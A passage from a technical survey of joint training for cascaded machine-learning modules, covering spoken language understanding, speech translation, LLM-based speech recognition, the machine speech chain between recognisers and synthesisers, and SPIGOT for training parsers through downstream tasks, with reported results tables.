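| From scratch | Joint, audio attention | 16.9 | 79.50 | 68.67 |
| BERT | Independent, text | 16.9 | 82.00 | 71.28 |
| BERT | Joint, text | 15.2 | 82.45 | 72.35 |

Without BERT, the richer interfaces helped the language module a little but hardly changed the transcripts. With BERT, joint training cut word errors by about 10%, the clearest improvement in transcripts among the systems in this section that pass text between modules. This may be because a better language module more accurately identifies which candidate transcripts lead to the right command. The pattern was similar for a different type of recogniser, whose word error rate after joint training through text was 16.4% with BERT and 17.5% without.

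The gain in understanding was smaller. The BERT module scored 85.97 on true transcripts, and recognition errors lowered that by 14.69 points. Joint training recovered 1.07 of those points, or about 7%. Switching from the untrained module to BERT added 3.72 points, more than three times as much. Raju and colleagues give 5–15% as the general improvement from joint training, but the systems without BERT mostly improved by less than that on SLURP.

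On SLURP, BERT improved the measures of understanding by 10–20% for speech input, but its advantage almost disappeared on a much larger dataset of 19,000 hours of requests to a voice assistant. Raju and colleagues point out that SLURP's 58 hours of recordings do not cover the ways in which people speak and phrase requests. BERT partly makes up for this because it has already seen many phrasings in text. With 19,000 hours, the recordings contain most of that variety, so a language module can learn it from scratch. This finding applies only to the language module, because Raju and colleagues pretrained their recognisers on another 23,000 hours of transcribed speech.

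Joint training still reduced semantic errors (wrong, missing or added slots and intents) on the larger dataset, by 16% with the text interface and by 22% with audio attention. Passing on richer information thus seems most useful when there is enough data to do without a pretrained language module.

### Speech translation

A speech translator is also a cascade, with a translation module in place of the language-understanding module. Translation quality is usually measured with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences the output shares with a human translation.

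Bahar, Bieschke and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation*, connected a pretrained recogniser to a pretrained translator by passing on word probabilities, so that gradients could reach the recogniser. The difficulty is that the translator had learned from whole words and handled mixtures badly. They therefore sharpened the probabilities:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^γ / Σⱼ pⱼ^γ

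Setting γ = 1 leaves the recogniser's word probabilities unchanged, while γ = 2 turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into about 0.69 and 0.31. A very large γ puts nearly all the probability on a single word. In a test before joint training, the combined system scored 21.9 BLEU with γ = 1 and 26.0 with γ = 2. Bahar and colleagues used γ = 1 during joint training, which passes more of the recogniser's uncertainty to the next module, and γ = 2 in the finished system.

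Joint training improved translation on most of the test sets, by up to 1.8 BLEU points. The training was then repeated with the recogniser frozen, so that only the translator could adapt. Freezing the recogniser kept its word error rate the same as before joint training.

| Task | BLEU, cascade | BLEU, joint | BLEU, recogniser frozen | WER, before | WER, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German talks (IWSLT) | 27.3 | 28.1 | 28.4 | 10.6 | 13.0 |
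| English–Spanish talks (MuST-C) | 30.2 | 30.6 | 30.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| English–French audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.2 | 16.2 | 16.0 |

On both sets of talks, joint training made the transcripts worse, and translations were better when the recogniser was frozen. The gain over the plain cascade therefore came from adapting the translator. The last stage of training used recordings paired with translations, apparently without a separate loss to keep the transcripts accurate.

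The recogniser probably lost some of its earlier skill while training on a smaller set of recordings. If it had instead learned to produce output that was more useful to the translator, the translations should have been better than with a frozen recogniser. On the German task, freezing just the recogniser's decoder, the part that writes the words, prevented nearly all of the damage, with a word error rate of 10.7% and the same 28.4 BLEU.

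*Searchable Hidden Intermediates for End-to-End Models of Decomposable Sequence Tasks* (Dalmia, Yan and colleagues, 2021) passes hidden vectors from the recogniser to a translator, but still produces a transcript. During training, the recogniser's decoder receives the correct previous words and computes a vector for predicting the next one. The translator reads these vectors, so no discrete choice blocks the gradient. The loss covers both the transcript and the translation.

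When the system is in use, the recogniser doesn't have the correct words, so it runs a beam search, which extends several partial transcripts at once and keeps the most probable ones. It then passes the vectors for the best transcript to the translator. Engineers can improve this search without retraining the translator, for instance by adding a separate language model that helps choose between transcripts.

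On Spanish telephone conversations translated into English, this system scored 52.6 BLEU, compared with 50.7 for the best cascade and 49.5 for a similar network without the searchable transcript. Letting the translator also use the audio encoder's output raised the score to 54.1. This helped most on recordings where the transcript was poor, because the translator could recover information the recogniser had lost.

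Dalmia and colleagues measured transcripts after joint training and found a word error rate of 22.6% on their development data, or 22.4% with access to the audio. They give no figure for the same recogniser trained alone, so it is not clear whether joint training made the transcripts better or worse. There is some evidence that the transcript still affected the translation. Feeding the correct words into the recogniser's decoder raised the translation score on the development data from 52.7 to 64.9. On recordings of a different kind, adding a language model cut the word error rate from 46.8% to 36.7% and raised BLEU from 11.8 to 14.4.

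### Does joint training beat a well-tuned cascade?

*Does Joint Training Really Help Cascaded Speech Translation?* (Tran, Thulke and colleagues, 2022) argues that many comparisons use a cascade that is too weak. Recordings with translations usually also have transcripts, so engineers can fine-tune the recogniser and the translator separately on the same material. This gives the cascade the same chance to adapt to the subject and style of the test.

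They tested Bahar and colleagues' method and one of their own, which trains on the recogniser's K best transcripts. If pₖ is the rescaled probability of transcript k, and qₖ is the probability that the translator gives the correct translation from it, training maximises

J = log Σₖ pₖqₖ

Differentiating with respect to the recogniser's score for transcript k gives

∂J/∂θₖ = pₖqₖ / Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ − pₖ

The first term is the transcript's share of the total probability of the correct translation. Suppose the recogniser gives two transcripts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the translator has a 0.1 probability of producing the correct translation from the first and 0.3 from the second. Their shares are 0.33 and 0.67, so the derivatives are −0.27 and +0.27. Training therefore shifts the recogniser towards the second transcript, which is easier to translate correctly.

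The results below are BLEU scores on the larger of two English–German test sets. In the last row, the system translates several transcripts and picks the most probable combination of transcript and translation, without joint training.

| System | Before separate fine-tuning | After separate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Joint training on word probabilities | 29.2 | 30.1 |
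| Joint training on several transcripts | 30.0 | 30.5 |
| Search over several transcripts only | 29.4 | 30.8 |

Joint training on several transcripts scored one point higher than the untuned cascade but no higher than the tuned one. On the other test set, both joint methods kept a 0.3-point lead after fine-tuning, but the search alone did equally well. Separate fine-tuning also reduced the recogniser's word error rate from 9.3% to 8.1%. Tran and colleagues do not report the recogniser's word error rate after joint training.

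Another experiment used the correct translation, which would be unavailable in normal use, to choose among the translations of the recogniser's four best transcripts. This scored 34.2, above the 33.7 that the translator reached with the true transcript. A good transcript was therefore often already among the four, and the problem was to select it. This makes better ranking an attractive alternative to joint training, although using the correct translation to pick the best of four would raise the score even if recognition were perfect.

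Tran and colleagues tested one language pair in one domain, but their result is consistent with Bahar and colleagues' result with a frozen recogniser. In both cases, most of the benefit came from giving a module suitable training data, and the gradient from translator to recogniser added little or nothing.

### Joining a speech encoder to a language model

Many recent systems keep only the recogniser's encoder and let a pretrained large language model write the text. *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026) describes the usual design. The encoder turns a recording x into a sequence of vectors H, and a projector, also called an adapter, converts them into vectors Z of the kind that the language model uses for words:

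H = Encoder(x)

Z = Projector(H)

The language model receives Z and a written instruction, such as a request to transcribe the recording. Canary-Qwen, for example, joins the FastConformer speech encoder to the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

The projector is small compared with the other parts. *LLaSO* (2025) uses a two-layer network as the projector between a speech encoder with about 640 million parameters and a language model with 3.2 billion. Each vector from this encoder covers about 40 milliseconds of audio.

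The loss is the one used to train language models in general, applied to the correct answer y:

L = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, Z, instruction)

Each term penalises the model when it gives a low probability to the correct next word or word piece. For speech recognition, y is the transcript.

This changes what a word error rate measures. In the older cascades, the recogniser passed its transcript to the next module, so the transcript's accuracy showed how well the recogniser worked. Here the transcript is the final output, and the encoder passes vectors to the language model, for which no correct values exist. A low word error rate shows that the encoder and the language model work well together, but the language model may be predicting words that the encoder failed to convey.

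Training usually starts with the projector alone. The language model can't use the projector's outputs at first, and freezing the large modules preserves what they have already learned. *LLaSO* first trains the projector on transcription, then trains it together with the language model on a wider range of speech tasks, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. The projector systems in *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) also begin with the projector, but then freeze it and adapt the language model. *Index-ASR Technical Report* (2026) updates the encoder as well as the adapter and the language model in its second stage.

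Engineers often adapt the language model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves its original weights fixed. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, and trains only B and A. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, LoRA of rank 8 trains 32,768 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. Training fewer numbers saves memory and limits how far the language model can move from its original behaviour.

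The same design can perform language understanding. *Approaching Dialogue State Tracking via Aligning Speech Encoders and LLMs* (2025) builds a system that keeps a running record of what a user has asked for. The paper first trains the encoder and connector on transcription with the language model frozen, because transcribed speech is far more plentiful than labelled dialogues. It then fine-tunes the system on transcripts and dialogue records together. Like Haghani and colleagues' joint model, the system still has to transcribe what the person said.

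### Frozen or joint training in the new design

The evidence on how much to unfreeze is mixed. *The Eloquence team submission for task 1 of MLC-SLM challenge* (2025) found that tuning the projector and the language model together generally worked better than tuning them in two stages. But *Reducing Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-based Speech Recognition Through Learnable Projection* (2026) reports that unfreezing the underlying models made training unstable and recognition worse on every dataset. Those experiments used batches of only four recordings, which might have contributed to the instability.

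The benefit of updating the encoder probably also depends on how much the recordings differ from its training data. *Joint ASR and Speaker Role Tagging with Serialized Output Training* (2025) trained Whisper, a recogniser with its own decoder, to transcribe conversations and label who was speaking. Freezing the encoder did the most harm on difficult speech. In one dataset, it raised the error rate by 10.9 percentage points for children and 4.8 for adults. In another, recorded with wearable microphones, it raised the rate by 20.5 points for the other people in the conversation but slightly lowered it for the wearer.

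*Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison for the encoder, projector and language-model design. Its procedure has four stages.

1. Train the encoder to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of speech.
2. Train the adapter alone, with the encoder and language model frozen.
3. Train the adapter and the language model with the encoder frozen. Meanwhile, a copy of the encoder continues to learn phonemes, and a newer version replaces the frozen one whenever it has changed enough.
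4. Train all three parts jointly on transcripts.

They then left out one stage at a time, training each version until its validation loss stopped improving. The table gives error rates in percent, measured in characters for Chinese and words for English. The last column gives the error rates for speech that mixes the two languages.

| Training | Mandarin | Chinese dialects | English | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
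| All four stages | 1.93 | 10.42 | 3.34 | 8.39 |
| Without joint training (stage 4) | 2.18 | 12.84 | 4.22 | 10.15 |
| Without preparation of the language model (stage 3) | 2.08 | 11.47 | 3.79 | 9.11 |

Joint training lowered the error rate in every category, by a relative 11–21%. These results support joint training more strongly than the speech translation results do, and the transcripts clearly improved. Skipping the preparatory stage worsened results roughly half as much as skipping joint training did, so the order of training matters as well.

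Xie and colleagues also argue that during joint training, gradients from the language model can push the encoder towards "linguistic shortcuts", in which it encodes likely words and loses detail about the sounds. The system might then hallucinate, writing fluent text that has little to do with the recording.

To look for this, they estimated how much information about phonemes a simple linear method could recover from the encoder, and how much information about meaning it could recover beyond that. In FireRedASR, an existing system, the phoneme measure fell after joint training and the meaning measure rose. In Voxtral, another existing system, both barely changed.

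Xie and colleagues counted a transcript as a hallucination if it was more than 50% longer than the true one and shared no words with it. With the preparatory stage, the rate fell from 0.198% to 0.122% on dialects and from 0.356% to 0.261% on mixed speech. This supports preparing the language model first, but it does not show that joint training causes hallucinations, because both versions had gone through joint training and they give no rate for the system before it.

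The measurements inside the encoder are also hard to interpret. The meaning measure ended up lower without the preparatory stage, which does not fit the idea that the encoder had drifted towards meaning. Even phoneme training lowered the phoneme measure and raised the meaning measure, and Xie and colleagues attribute that change to the form of the training loss, not to lost information about sounds. The same pattern in FireRedASR might also have a harmless cause.

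Another option is to make the interface readable again. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* also tests systems in which the speech module writes phonemes and the language model turns them into words. The language model trains on eight phoneme sequences per recording, sampled at random from the speech module's output. It therefore learns to handle varied and imperfect input, much like the second stage in Haghani and colleagues' best cascade. Because the speech module is frozen at this stage, training the language model cannot change what the phonemes mean, and a person can check them against the recording.

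## How do recognition and synthesis train each other without transcripts?

A recogniser normally learns from recordings that people have transcribed. Transcribing speech is expensive, but recordings without transcripts and text without recordings are both easy to collect, and a speech synthesiser lets engineers use both. With an untranscribed recording, the synthesiser reads the recogniser's transcript aloud and a consistency loss compares the result with the recording, as described earlier. With text, the synthesiser reads a sentence aloud, the recogniser transcribes it, and the loss compares the transcript with the sentence.

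### The machine speech chain

Tjandra, Sakti and Nakamura called this closed loop the machine speech chain in *Listening while Speaking* (2017). They started with a recogniser and a synthesiser trained on a small set of paired data (recordings with transcripts), then repeated four steps.

1. Take a recording x with its transcript y. Measure how well the recogniser predicts y from x (L_ASR) and how well the synthesiser produces x from y (L_TTS).
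2. Take a recording x with no transcript. The recogniser writes a transcript ŷ, the synthesiser turns ŷ back into speech, and L_speech measures how far that speech is from x.
3. Take a sentence y with no recording. The synthesiser produces speech x̂, and L_text measures how improbable the recogniser finds y as a transcript of x̂.
4. Add the losses together and update both modules.

In symbols:

L_speech = distance(x, TTS(ŷ)), where ŷ = ASR(x)

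L_text = −log p(y | x̂), where x̂ = TTS(y)

L = α(L_ASR + L_TTS) + β(L_speech + L_text)

The weights α and β balance the paired data against the round trips. The distance is mainly the squared difference between spectrograms, which record how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time.

Each round trip updates only its second module, as Tjandra, Sakti and Nakamura (2018) explain in *End-to-End Feedback Loss in Speech Chain Framework via Straight-Through Estimator*. In the round trip from speech to text and back, L_speech trains only the synthesiser, because the discrete transcript blocks the gradient to the recogniser. In the round trip from text to speech and back, L_text trains only the recogniser. The speech in the middle of that trip is continuous, so a gradient could have reached the synthesiser, but the researchers did not use it.

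In this arrangement, the synthesiser always learns to produce a real recording and the recogniser always learns to produce real text, so each module's mistakes affect the other's input but not its target.

The first experiment used travel phrases, with 10,000 pairs, 40,000 recordings without transcripts and 40,000 sentences without recordings. The loop cut the character error rate (like the word error rate, but counted in characters) from 10.06% to 5.44%. But all the speech came from Google's synthesiser, so the recogniser only had to transcribe one artificial voice. The second experiment used real recordings of about 50 people, with 80 pairs per person, and the character error rate fell from 26.47% to 19.99%.

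The weight on the paired data, α, mattered more in the second experiment. Raising α from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered the error from 22.55% to 19.99% with many voices, but raised the error slightly with one voice. Tjandra and colleagues suggest that modules that start out weaker need more weight on the paired data.

### Why the loop needs a speaker model

A transcript records the words but not the voice. Many recordings can share the same transcript, so text alone doesn't determine which one the synthesiser should reproduce. L_speech would stay high even if every transcript were perfect, and the synthesiser could do no better than a rough average of all the voices. The 2017 system gave the synthesiser a code for each speaker in the training set, but had none for anyone else.

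In *Machine Speech Chain with One-shot Speaker Adaptation*, Tjandra, Sakti and Nakamura (2018) added DeepSpeaker, a network that converts a single recording into a vector describing the speaker's voice. When the loop starts from a recording, the synthesiser receives the recogniser's transcript and the vector for that recording. When it starts from text, the vector comes from a randomly chosen recording, so the recogniser is trained on many voices.

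They tested this on the Wall Street Journal corpus of newspaper text read aloud, with 16 hours of paired data and 66 hours of unpaired data from other speakers. The character error rate fell from 17.35% to 9.86%. Training on transcripts for all the recordings gave 7.12%, so the loop achieved about 73% of the improvement that the extra transcripts gave. A simpler method, which used the recogniser's own transcripts as labels, reached 14.58%.

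The synthesiser could also bypass the transcript if the speaker vector carried the words as well as the voice. It could then reconstruct the recording from the vector alone, and L_speech would no longer depend on whether the transcript was right. *Semi-supervised Sequence-to-sequence ASR using Unpaired Speech and Text* (Baskar, Watanabe and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with speaker vectors designed to keep the characteristics of the voice but not the general structure of the signal, so the model cannot simply copy the recording.

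### Sending the error back to the recogniser

In the 2017 loop, an untranscribed recording helps the recogniser only indirectly, by improving the synthesiser that later generates speech for training the recogniser. *Cycle-Consistency Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Hori, Astudillo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to update the recogniser directly from such recordings.

They replaced the synthesiser with a text-to-encoder model, which takes a transcript and predicts the recogniser's encoder states, the vectors that its encoder computes from the recording. These vectors carry less information about the voice than the recording does, so predicting them from text is a more reasonable task. The procedure for one recording X is as follows.

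1. The encoder turns X into a sequence of states H(X).
2. The recogniser draws five transcripts C₁ to C₅ at random from its own probabilities.
3. The text-to-encoder model predicts a sequence of states Ĥ(Cₙ) from each transcript.
4. The loss ℓₙ measures the difference between Ĥ(Cₙ) and H(X).
5. The score-function estimator makes transcripts with low losses more likely:

gradient ≈ (1/5) Σₙ (ℓₙ − b) ∇ log p(Cₙ | X)

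Here b is a baseline. Hori and colleagues call the loss end-to-end differentiable because the average loss over transcripts changes smoothly with the recogniser's parameters, even though no gradient passes through the characters of any one transcript.

Letting the recogniser's encoder supply the target is risky because, if the encoder produced the same states for every recording, they would be very easy to predict from any transcript. The exact gradient of the average loss contains a second term that would reward such a change, because H(X) depends on the encoder's parameters. The formula above omits that term, treating H(X) as fixed. The text-to-encoder model also appears to stay fixed during this stage, which makes it harder for the two models to drift together towards new meanings for the same characters.

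Hori and colleagues trained on audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech corpus, 100 hours with transcripts and 360 hours without. Using the untranscribed recordings in the loop lowered the word error rate from 25.2% to 21.5%. With transcripts for all 460 hours, the error rate was 11.8%, so the loop closed only about 28% of the gap. A language model that helped choose the words at test time lowered the final error rate to 19.5%.

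Training the recogniser on its own transcripts without a reconstruction loss raised the word error rate to 89.3% when the label was its single best transcript, and gave 27.7% with five sampled transcripts. This is strong evidence that comparing the transcript with the recording adds information the recogniser doesn't already have.

Tjandra and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, an alternative to sampling, to send the synthesiser's reconstruction error back to the recogniser. The character error rate on the Wall Street Journal corpus fell from 6.43% to 5.70%. All the recordings in that experiment had transcripts, and the recogniser kept its usual transcript loss. The result shows that adding the synthesiser's gradient to a transcript loss can help, but not that the gradient can replace that loss.

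Baskar and colleagues combined both directions in one loss and returned to reconstructing speech features instead of encoder states. This did slightly better in a direct comparison on LibriSpeech, with a word error rate of 20.1% against 20.7%. Adding both unpaired speech and unpaired text to the paired data lowered the rate from 21.0% to 17.5%.

### What keeps the transcripts correct?

The recogniser and synthesiser can complete both round trips and still use the wrong words. Suppose the recogniser writes "feet" for the sound of "heat" and "heat" for the sound of "feet", and the synthesiser reverses the swap. Every recording and every sentence comes back as it went in, so L_speech and L_text are as low as they would be with correct transcripts.

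Paired data rules out the swap, since one transcribed recording of "heat" is enough to give the swapped modules a high loss. Pretraining makes the swap less likely because gradient descent begins near the correct solution, but the swapped solution still has an equally low round-trip loss. A language model helps because it assigns a low probability to sentences like "turn down the feet".

The clearest evidence about paired data comes from Ren, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Almost Unsupervised Text to Speech and Automatic Speech Recognition*. They used about 24 hours of recordings by one English speaker and hid which transcript matched most of the recordings. Their loop works much like the 2017 speech chain, but they also trained the modules to repair damaged speech and text, and to produce sequences forwards and backwards. They then varied the number of matched pairs. The error rates below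 count phonemes, and speech quality is the average listener rating.

| Paired recordings | Phoneme error rate | Speech quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.2% | no meaningful speech |
| 200 | 11.7% | 2.45 |
| 300 | 8.4% | 2.49 |
| 400 | 5.2% | 2.64 |
| 500 | 4.4% | 2.78 |

The loop failed with 100 pairs but worked fairly well with 200, or about 20 minutes of speech. A system trained only on the 200 pairs had an error rate of 72.3%. Learning to repair damaged sequences reduced this to 52.0%, and adding the loop reduced it further to 15.3%.

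The text in the unpaired data still contained the correct transcript of every recording. To test whether this was why the data helped, Ren and colleagues took the recordings from one half of the data and the text from the other half, and found no difference in accuracy.

Baskar and colleagues found a similar weakness with very little paired data. The table gives word error rates on the Wall Street Journal corpus.

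| Unpaired data | 2 hours paired | 5 hours paired | 10 hours paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 41.5 | 33.7 |
| 14 hours of speech | 49.8 | 39.9 | 29.8 |
| 67 hours of speech | 51.9 | 38.8 | 28.4 |
| 67 hours of text | 39.6 | 36.8 | 29.6 |
| 67 hours of both | 41.4 | 34.2 | 27.7 |

With 2 hours of paired data, extra untranscribed speech made the recogniser worse, whether it was added to 14 hours of speech or 67 hours of text, but with 5 or 10 hours of paired data it helped. Baskar and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting. The result is also consistent with the round trip reinforcing a poor recogniser's mistakes, though they did not inspect the transcripts for this.

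The reconstruction test is also easier than it sounds, because their synthesiser, like the one in the speech chain, predicts each moment of the recording with access to the true earlier moments. It can probably continue a sound reasonably well even when the transcript is slightly wrong, which would weaken the penalty for small errors.

In *EAT*, Baskar, Burget and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that cycle consistency may not be strict enough to exclude wrong transcripts. In one example, the recogniser trained on pairs wrote "general" correctly but wrote "lat" for "lot". Training with the loop corrected "lot" and introduced "deneral". They attribute this partly to overfitting on the paired examples, and change the schedule on which the recogniser receives them. They also add a language-model penalty to the speech-only loss:

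L = average over transcripts of [L_TTS(X | Y) + β·L_LM(Y)]

where Y is a sampled transcript of the recording X and L_LM is high for improbable text. "Deneral" may cost little in reconstruction because it sounds so much like "general", but a language model should find it very unlikely.

On the harder LibriSpeech test set, with 100 hours of paired data and 360 hours of speech, adding the penalty lowered the word error rate from 25.0% to 19.0%. The paper lists exactly the same error rates for a different system, so one of the two entries could be a copying mistake. In a separate comparison that also used unpaired text, the penalty lowered the rate from 20.4% to 15.2%. Every system had a language model at test time, so the gain must come from using one during training.

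The penalty helped much less on Pashto telephone speech. With 5 hours of paired data and the rest as speech alone, the word error rate fell from 61.4% to 60.1%, and with 10 hours it fell from 55.0% to 54.8%. One reason may be that the LibriSpeech language model was trained on the text of all 460 hours, which apparently included the true transcripts of the "untranscribed" recordings, while the Pashto language model was trained on outside text.

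Pretraining is not essential, because Ren and colleagues trained their modules from scratch on the paired and unpaired data together. But none of these papers compares the same loop with and without pretraining, so it is hard to say how much it contributes. Some evidence suggests that pairs are not strictly necessary either. In *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) train a recogniser on unpaired speech and text alone. They use masked language modelling, in which a model predicts hidden parts of a sequence. They report character error rates up to 40% lower than those of earlier unpaired methods on LibriSpeech, and say that some of those methods were unstable in training.

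The consistency loss is a poor guide to whether the training has worked. In Hori and colleagues' experiment, the loss fell during training, while accuracy on transcribed validation recordings rose unevenly. They chose the model from the sixth pass through the data. Even a project that trains mostly without transcripts needs some transcribed speech for testing.

### Recent versions of the loop

*TokenChain* (Wang and Nakamura, 2025) rebuilt the speech chain with discrete speech tokens, which are codes for short stretches of sound. The recogniser turns tokens into text, a second model turns the text back into tokens, and the straight-through or Gumbel-softmax estimator carries the gradient between them. Like the 2018 straight-through experiment, this system has a transcript for every recording.

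Wang and Nakamura report that adapting a recogniser and synthesiser to recorded talks by training them in a loop cut the recogniser's word error rate from 29.0% to 12.6%. The same training without the loop reached 13.5%, so the loop accounts for only 0.9 of the 16.4 percentage points. On LibriSpeech, the setting that was best for the recogniser made the synthesised speech harder to transcribe, raising its error rate from 11.78% to 12.73%. A different setting improved both modules.

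Other engineers use the round trip to choose training data. In *Capability-Guided Iterative Online Optimization of Cascaded Spoken-Dialogue Modules*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) start with two strong existing models, the recogniser Whisper large-v3 and the synthesiser CosyVoice2. They measure which model makes fewer errors in a given domain, then use it to produce training data for the other.

For Japanese, Whisper was the teacher. It transcribed real recordings, CosyVoice2 synthesized speech from the transcripts, and Whisper transcribed that speech. If the two transcripts were close enough and Whisper's confidence in the first was high, CosyVoice2 trained on the first transcript and the original recording. CosyVoice2's character error rate, measured by transcribing its speech, fell from 14.85% to 11.18%. For Mandarin, CosyVoice2 was the teacher, and Whisper's error rate fell from 14.18%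 to 10.77%.

The round-trip check in the Japanese case can miss transcription errors. If Whisper mishears "heat" as "feet" and CosyVoice2 then says "feet" clearly, the second transcript is also "feet" and the example passes. Because the check only compares the two transcripts with each other, only Whisper's confidence score can keep a plausible mistake out of the training set. Qiu and colleagues also tested producing new data as the models improved. This helped Whisper, but CosyVoice2 did slightly better in Japanese, and better in Mandarin, with data produced once at the beginning.

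For languages with little paired data, *Align2Speak* (2025) uses only the half of the loop that starts from text. It fine-tunes a multilingual synthesiser on a few paired recordings, then applies reinforcement learning with unpaired text. The rewards come from a pretrained recogniser, a speaker-verification model and a model that estimates audio quality. *SwanVoice* (2026) likewise rewards a synthesiser when a phoneme recogniser recovers the intended sounds, without sending gradients through the recogniser. A fixed recogniser can't learn a private code with the synthesiser, but the synthesiser might still find sounds that the recogniser transcribes correctly and people find odd. *Align2Speak*'s extra rewards for voice and audio quality should make that less likely.

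*CycleSpeech* (Liao, Han et al., 2026) applies the loop to a speech language model and replaces the transcript with a voice profile, which lists features such as the speaker's age, accent, emotion and speaking speed. One set of added parameters, the generator, produces speech from an instruction, and another, the profiler, infers a profile from speech. The generator receives a reward when the inferred profile matches the intended one. The profiler receives part of its reward when the generator can recreate the original speaking style from the profile it inferred.

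Without fixed labels, the two sets of parameters could converge on their own meaning for "young" or "fast". Liao and colleagues therefore compare every inferred profile with a fixed annotation, and this comparison provides 70% of the generator's reward and 60% of the profiler's. They also penalise the model for moving far from its behaviour before reinforcement learning. The trained model's speech matched the instructions more often than the original model's, by 4.5 percentage points in Chinese and 10.1 in English. Other AI models wrote most of the annotations, though, and human annotators agreed with them 96.7% of the time on gender but only 70.8% on emotion.

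## How can a parser be trained through the task that uses its output?

A parser takes a sentence and outputs a structure that shows how its words fit together. Another module can then use that structure, for instance to judge whether a film review is positive. Correct parses for training are expensive because expert linguists have to write them, so it would help if the next module's errors could also train the parser. But the parser's discrete choices block the gradient, as a transcript does. A parse also has to be well formed, and an arbitrary set of links between words usually isn't, whereas any string of words can serve as a transcript.

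### Syntactic and semantic dependencies

A syntactic dependency parse describes the grammar of a sentence as a rooted tree, as *Who is the root in a syntactic dependency structure?* (2025) explains. One word is the root, and every other word has exactly one head, the word it depends on. A semantic dependency parse describes the meaning, such as who does what, as a graph in which a word can have several heads or none. Each link (or arc) is labeled with its type of relation. The two parses of "Anna wants to sleep" are as follows.

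| Word | Syntactic head | Semantic heads |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | wants | wants, sleep |
| wants | none (root) | none |
| to | sleep | none |
| sleep | wants | wants |

"Anna" has two semantic heads because Anna does the wanting and would also do the sleeping. The word "to" has a grammatical role but adds no meaning of its own here.

### How SPIGOT works

*Backpropagating through Structured Argmax using a SPIGOT* (Peng, Thomson and Smith, 2018) introduced a way to train a parser through the module that follows it. SPIGOT stands for "structured projection of intermediate gradients optimization technique".

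The parser gives a score to every possible arc and outputs the valid tree with the highest total. A list ẑ represents this tree, with a 1 for each arc in the tree and a 0 for every other arc. The next module combines each word's vector with the vector of its head. Backpropagation can therefore compute g, the gradient of the end loss with respect to ẑ, which measures how the loss would change if each arc were slightly stronger. It cannot get from ẑ back to the scores, because the tree is a discrete choice. SPIGOT bridges this gap with three equations:

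p̂ = ẑ − ηg

z̃ = proj(p̂)

gₛ = ẑ − z̃

The first equation takes a gradient step of size η, as if the tree were a set of adjustable parameters. The second projects the result onto the set of valid structures, replacing it with the nearest point in that set. The set includes mixtures, such as a word whose head is half one word and half another. The third equation gives gₛ, a substitute for the missing gradient with respect to the scores, and ordinary backpropagation continues from there.

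Suppose the parser is choosing a head for "Anna" from "wants", "sleep" and "to", in that order. It picks "wants", so ẑ = (1, 0, 0). The gradient is (0.6, −0.4, 0.1), so a stronger link to "sleep" would reduce the end loss. With a step size of 1, the three equations give:

p̂ = (1, 0, 0) − (0.6, −0.4, 0.1) = (0.4, 0.4, −0.1)

z̃ = (0.5, 0.5, 0)

gₛ = (1, 0, 0) − (0.5, 0.5, 0) = (0.5, −0.5, 0)

The point p̂ is not a valid choice of head, because one value is negative and the three add up to 0.7 instead of 1. The nearest point with no negative values and a total of 1 is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Gradient descent then lowers the score of "wants", raises the score of "sleep" by the same amount, and leaves the score of "to" unchanged.

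The straight-through estimator would pass on (0.6, −0.4, 0.1) unchanged, which would also lower the score of "to" even though the parser had not chosen it. The methods also differ when the end loss already favours the chosen head. If the gradient were (−0.4, 0.2, 0.1), p̂ would be (1.4, −0.2, −0.1) and the projection would return it to (1, 0, 0). SPIGOT would then make no change, while the straight-through estimator would keep raising the score of "wants".

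Enforcing every rule of a valid tree during projection was too slow, so Peng and colleagues required only that the weights on each word's possible heads add up to one. The projected point can therefore contain a loop in which two words are each other's head. The parser's output is still a proper tree, because this looser constraint applies only to the backward pass.

*Understanding the Mechanics of SPIGOT* interprets z̃ as a guess at the correct label, and the update as training the parser on that guess. In this view, SPIGOT creates an intermediate loss even though there is no label. But the guess comes from the end loss, so it favours a tree that would help the next module, which may be grammatically wrong. In the example, SPIGOT pushes the parser towards attaching "Anna" to "sleep", which is one of its semantic heads but not its syntactic head.

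### Results with labelled parses

Peng and colleagues first used a syntactic parser to help a semantic parser. They trained both from scratch on newspaper sentences, with one loss on the syntactic trees and another on the semantic graphs. The pipeline baseline used a syntactic parser they had trained beforehand. Another baseline, structured attention, gave the semantic parser the probability of each arc instead of a single tree.

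The table gives labelled F1, which counts an arc as correct only if its label is also correct. DM and PSD are two schemes for annotating semantic dependencies. The "other text" columns show results on the Brown corpus, which contains kinds of writing that differ from those in the training data.

| System | DM, news | DM, other text | PSD, news | PSD, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No syntactic parser | 89.4 | 84.5 | 77.6 | 75.3 |
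| Pipeline | 90.8 | 85.8 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Structured attention | 90.6 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 75.9 |
| Straight-through | 91.1 | 86.4 | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| SPIGOT | 91.6 | 86.7 | 78.9 | 77.1 |

Both methods that sent a gradient through a discrete tree beat the pipeline in every column. SPIGOT was the best method on DM. On PSD, it tied with straight-through on news, but when labels were ignored, straight-through was 0.3 points better on both kinds of text.

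This is better evidence for joint training than the speech translation results, where freezing the recogniser worked as well or better. Some of the gain might still come from the varied, imperfect trees the semantic parser was trained on rather than from the gradient, as with the randomly drawn characters in Haghani and colleagues' speech system.

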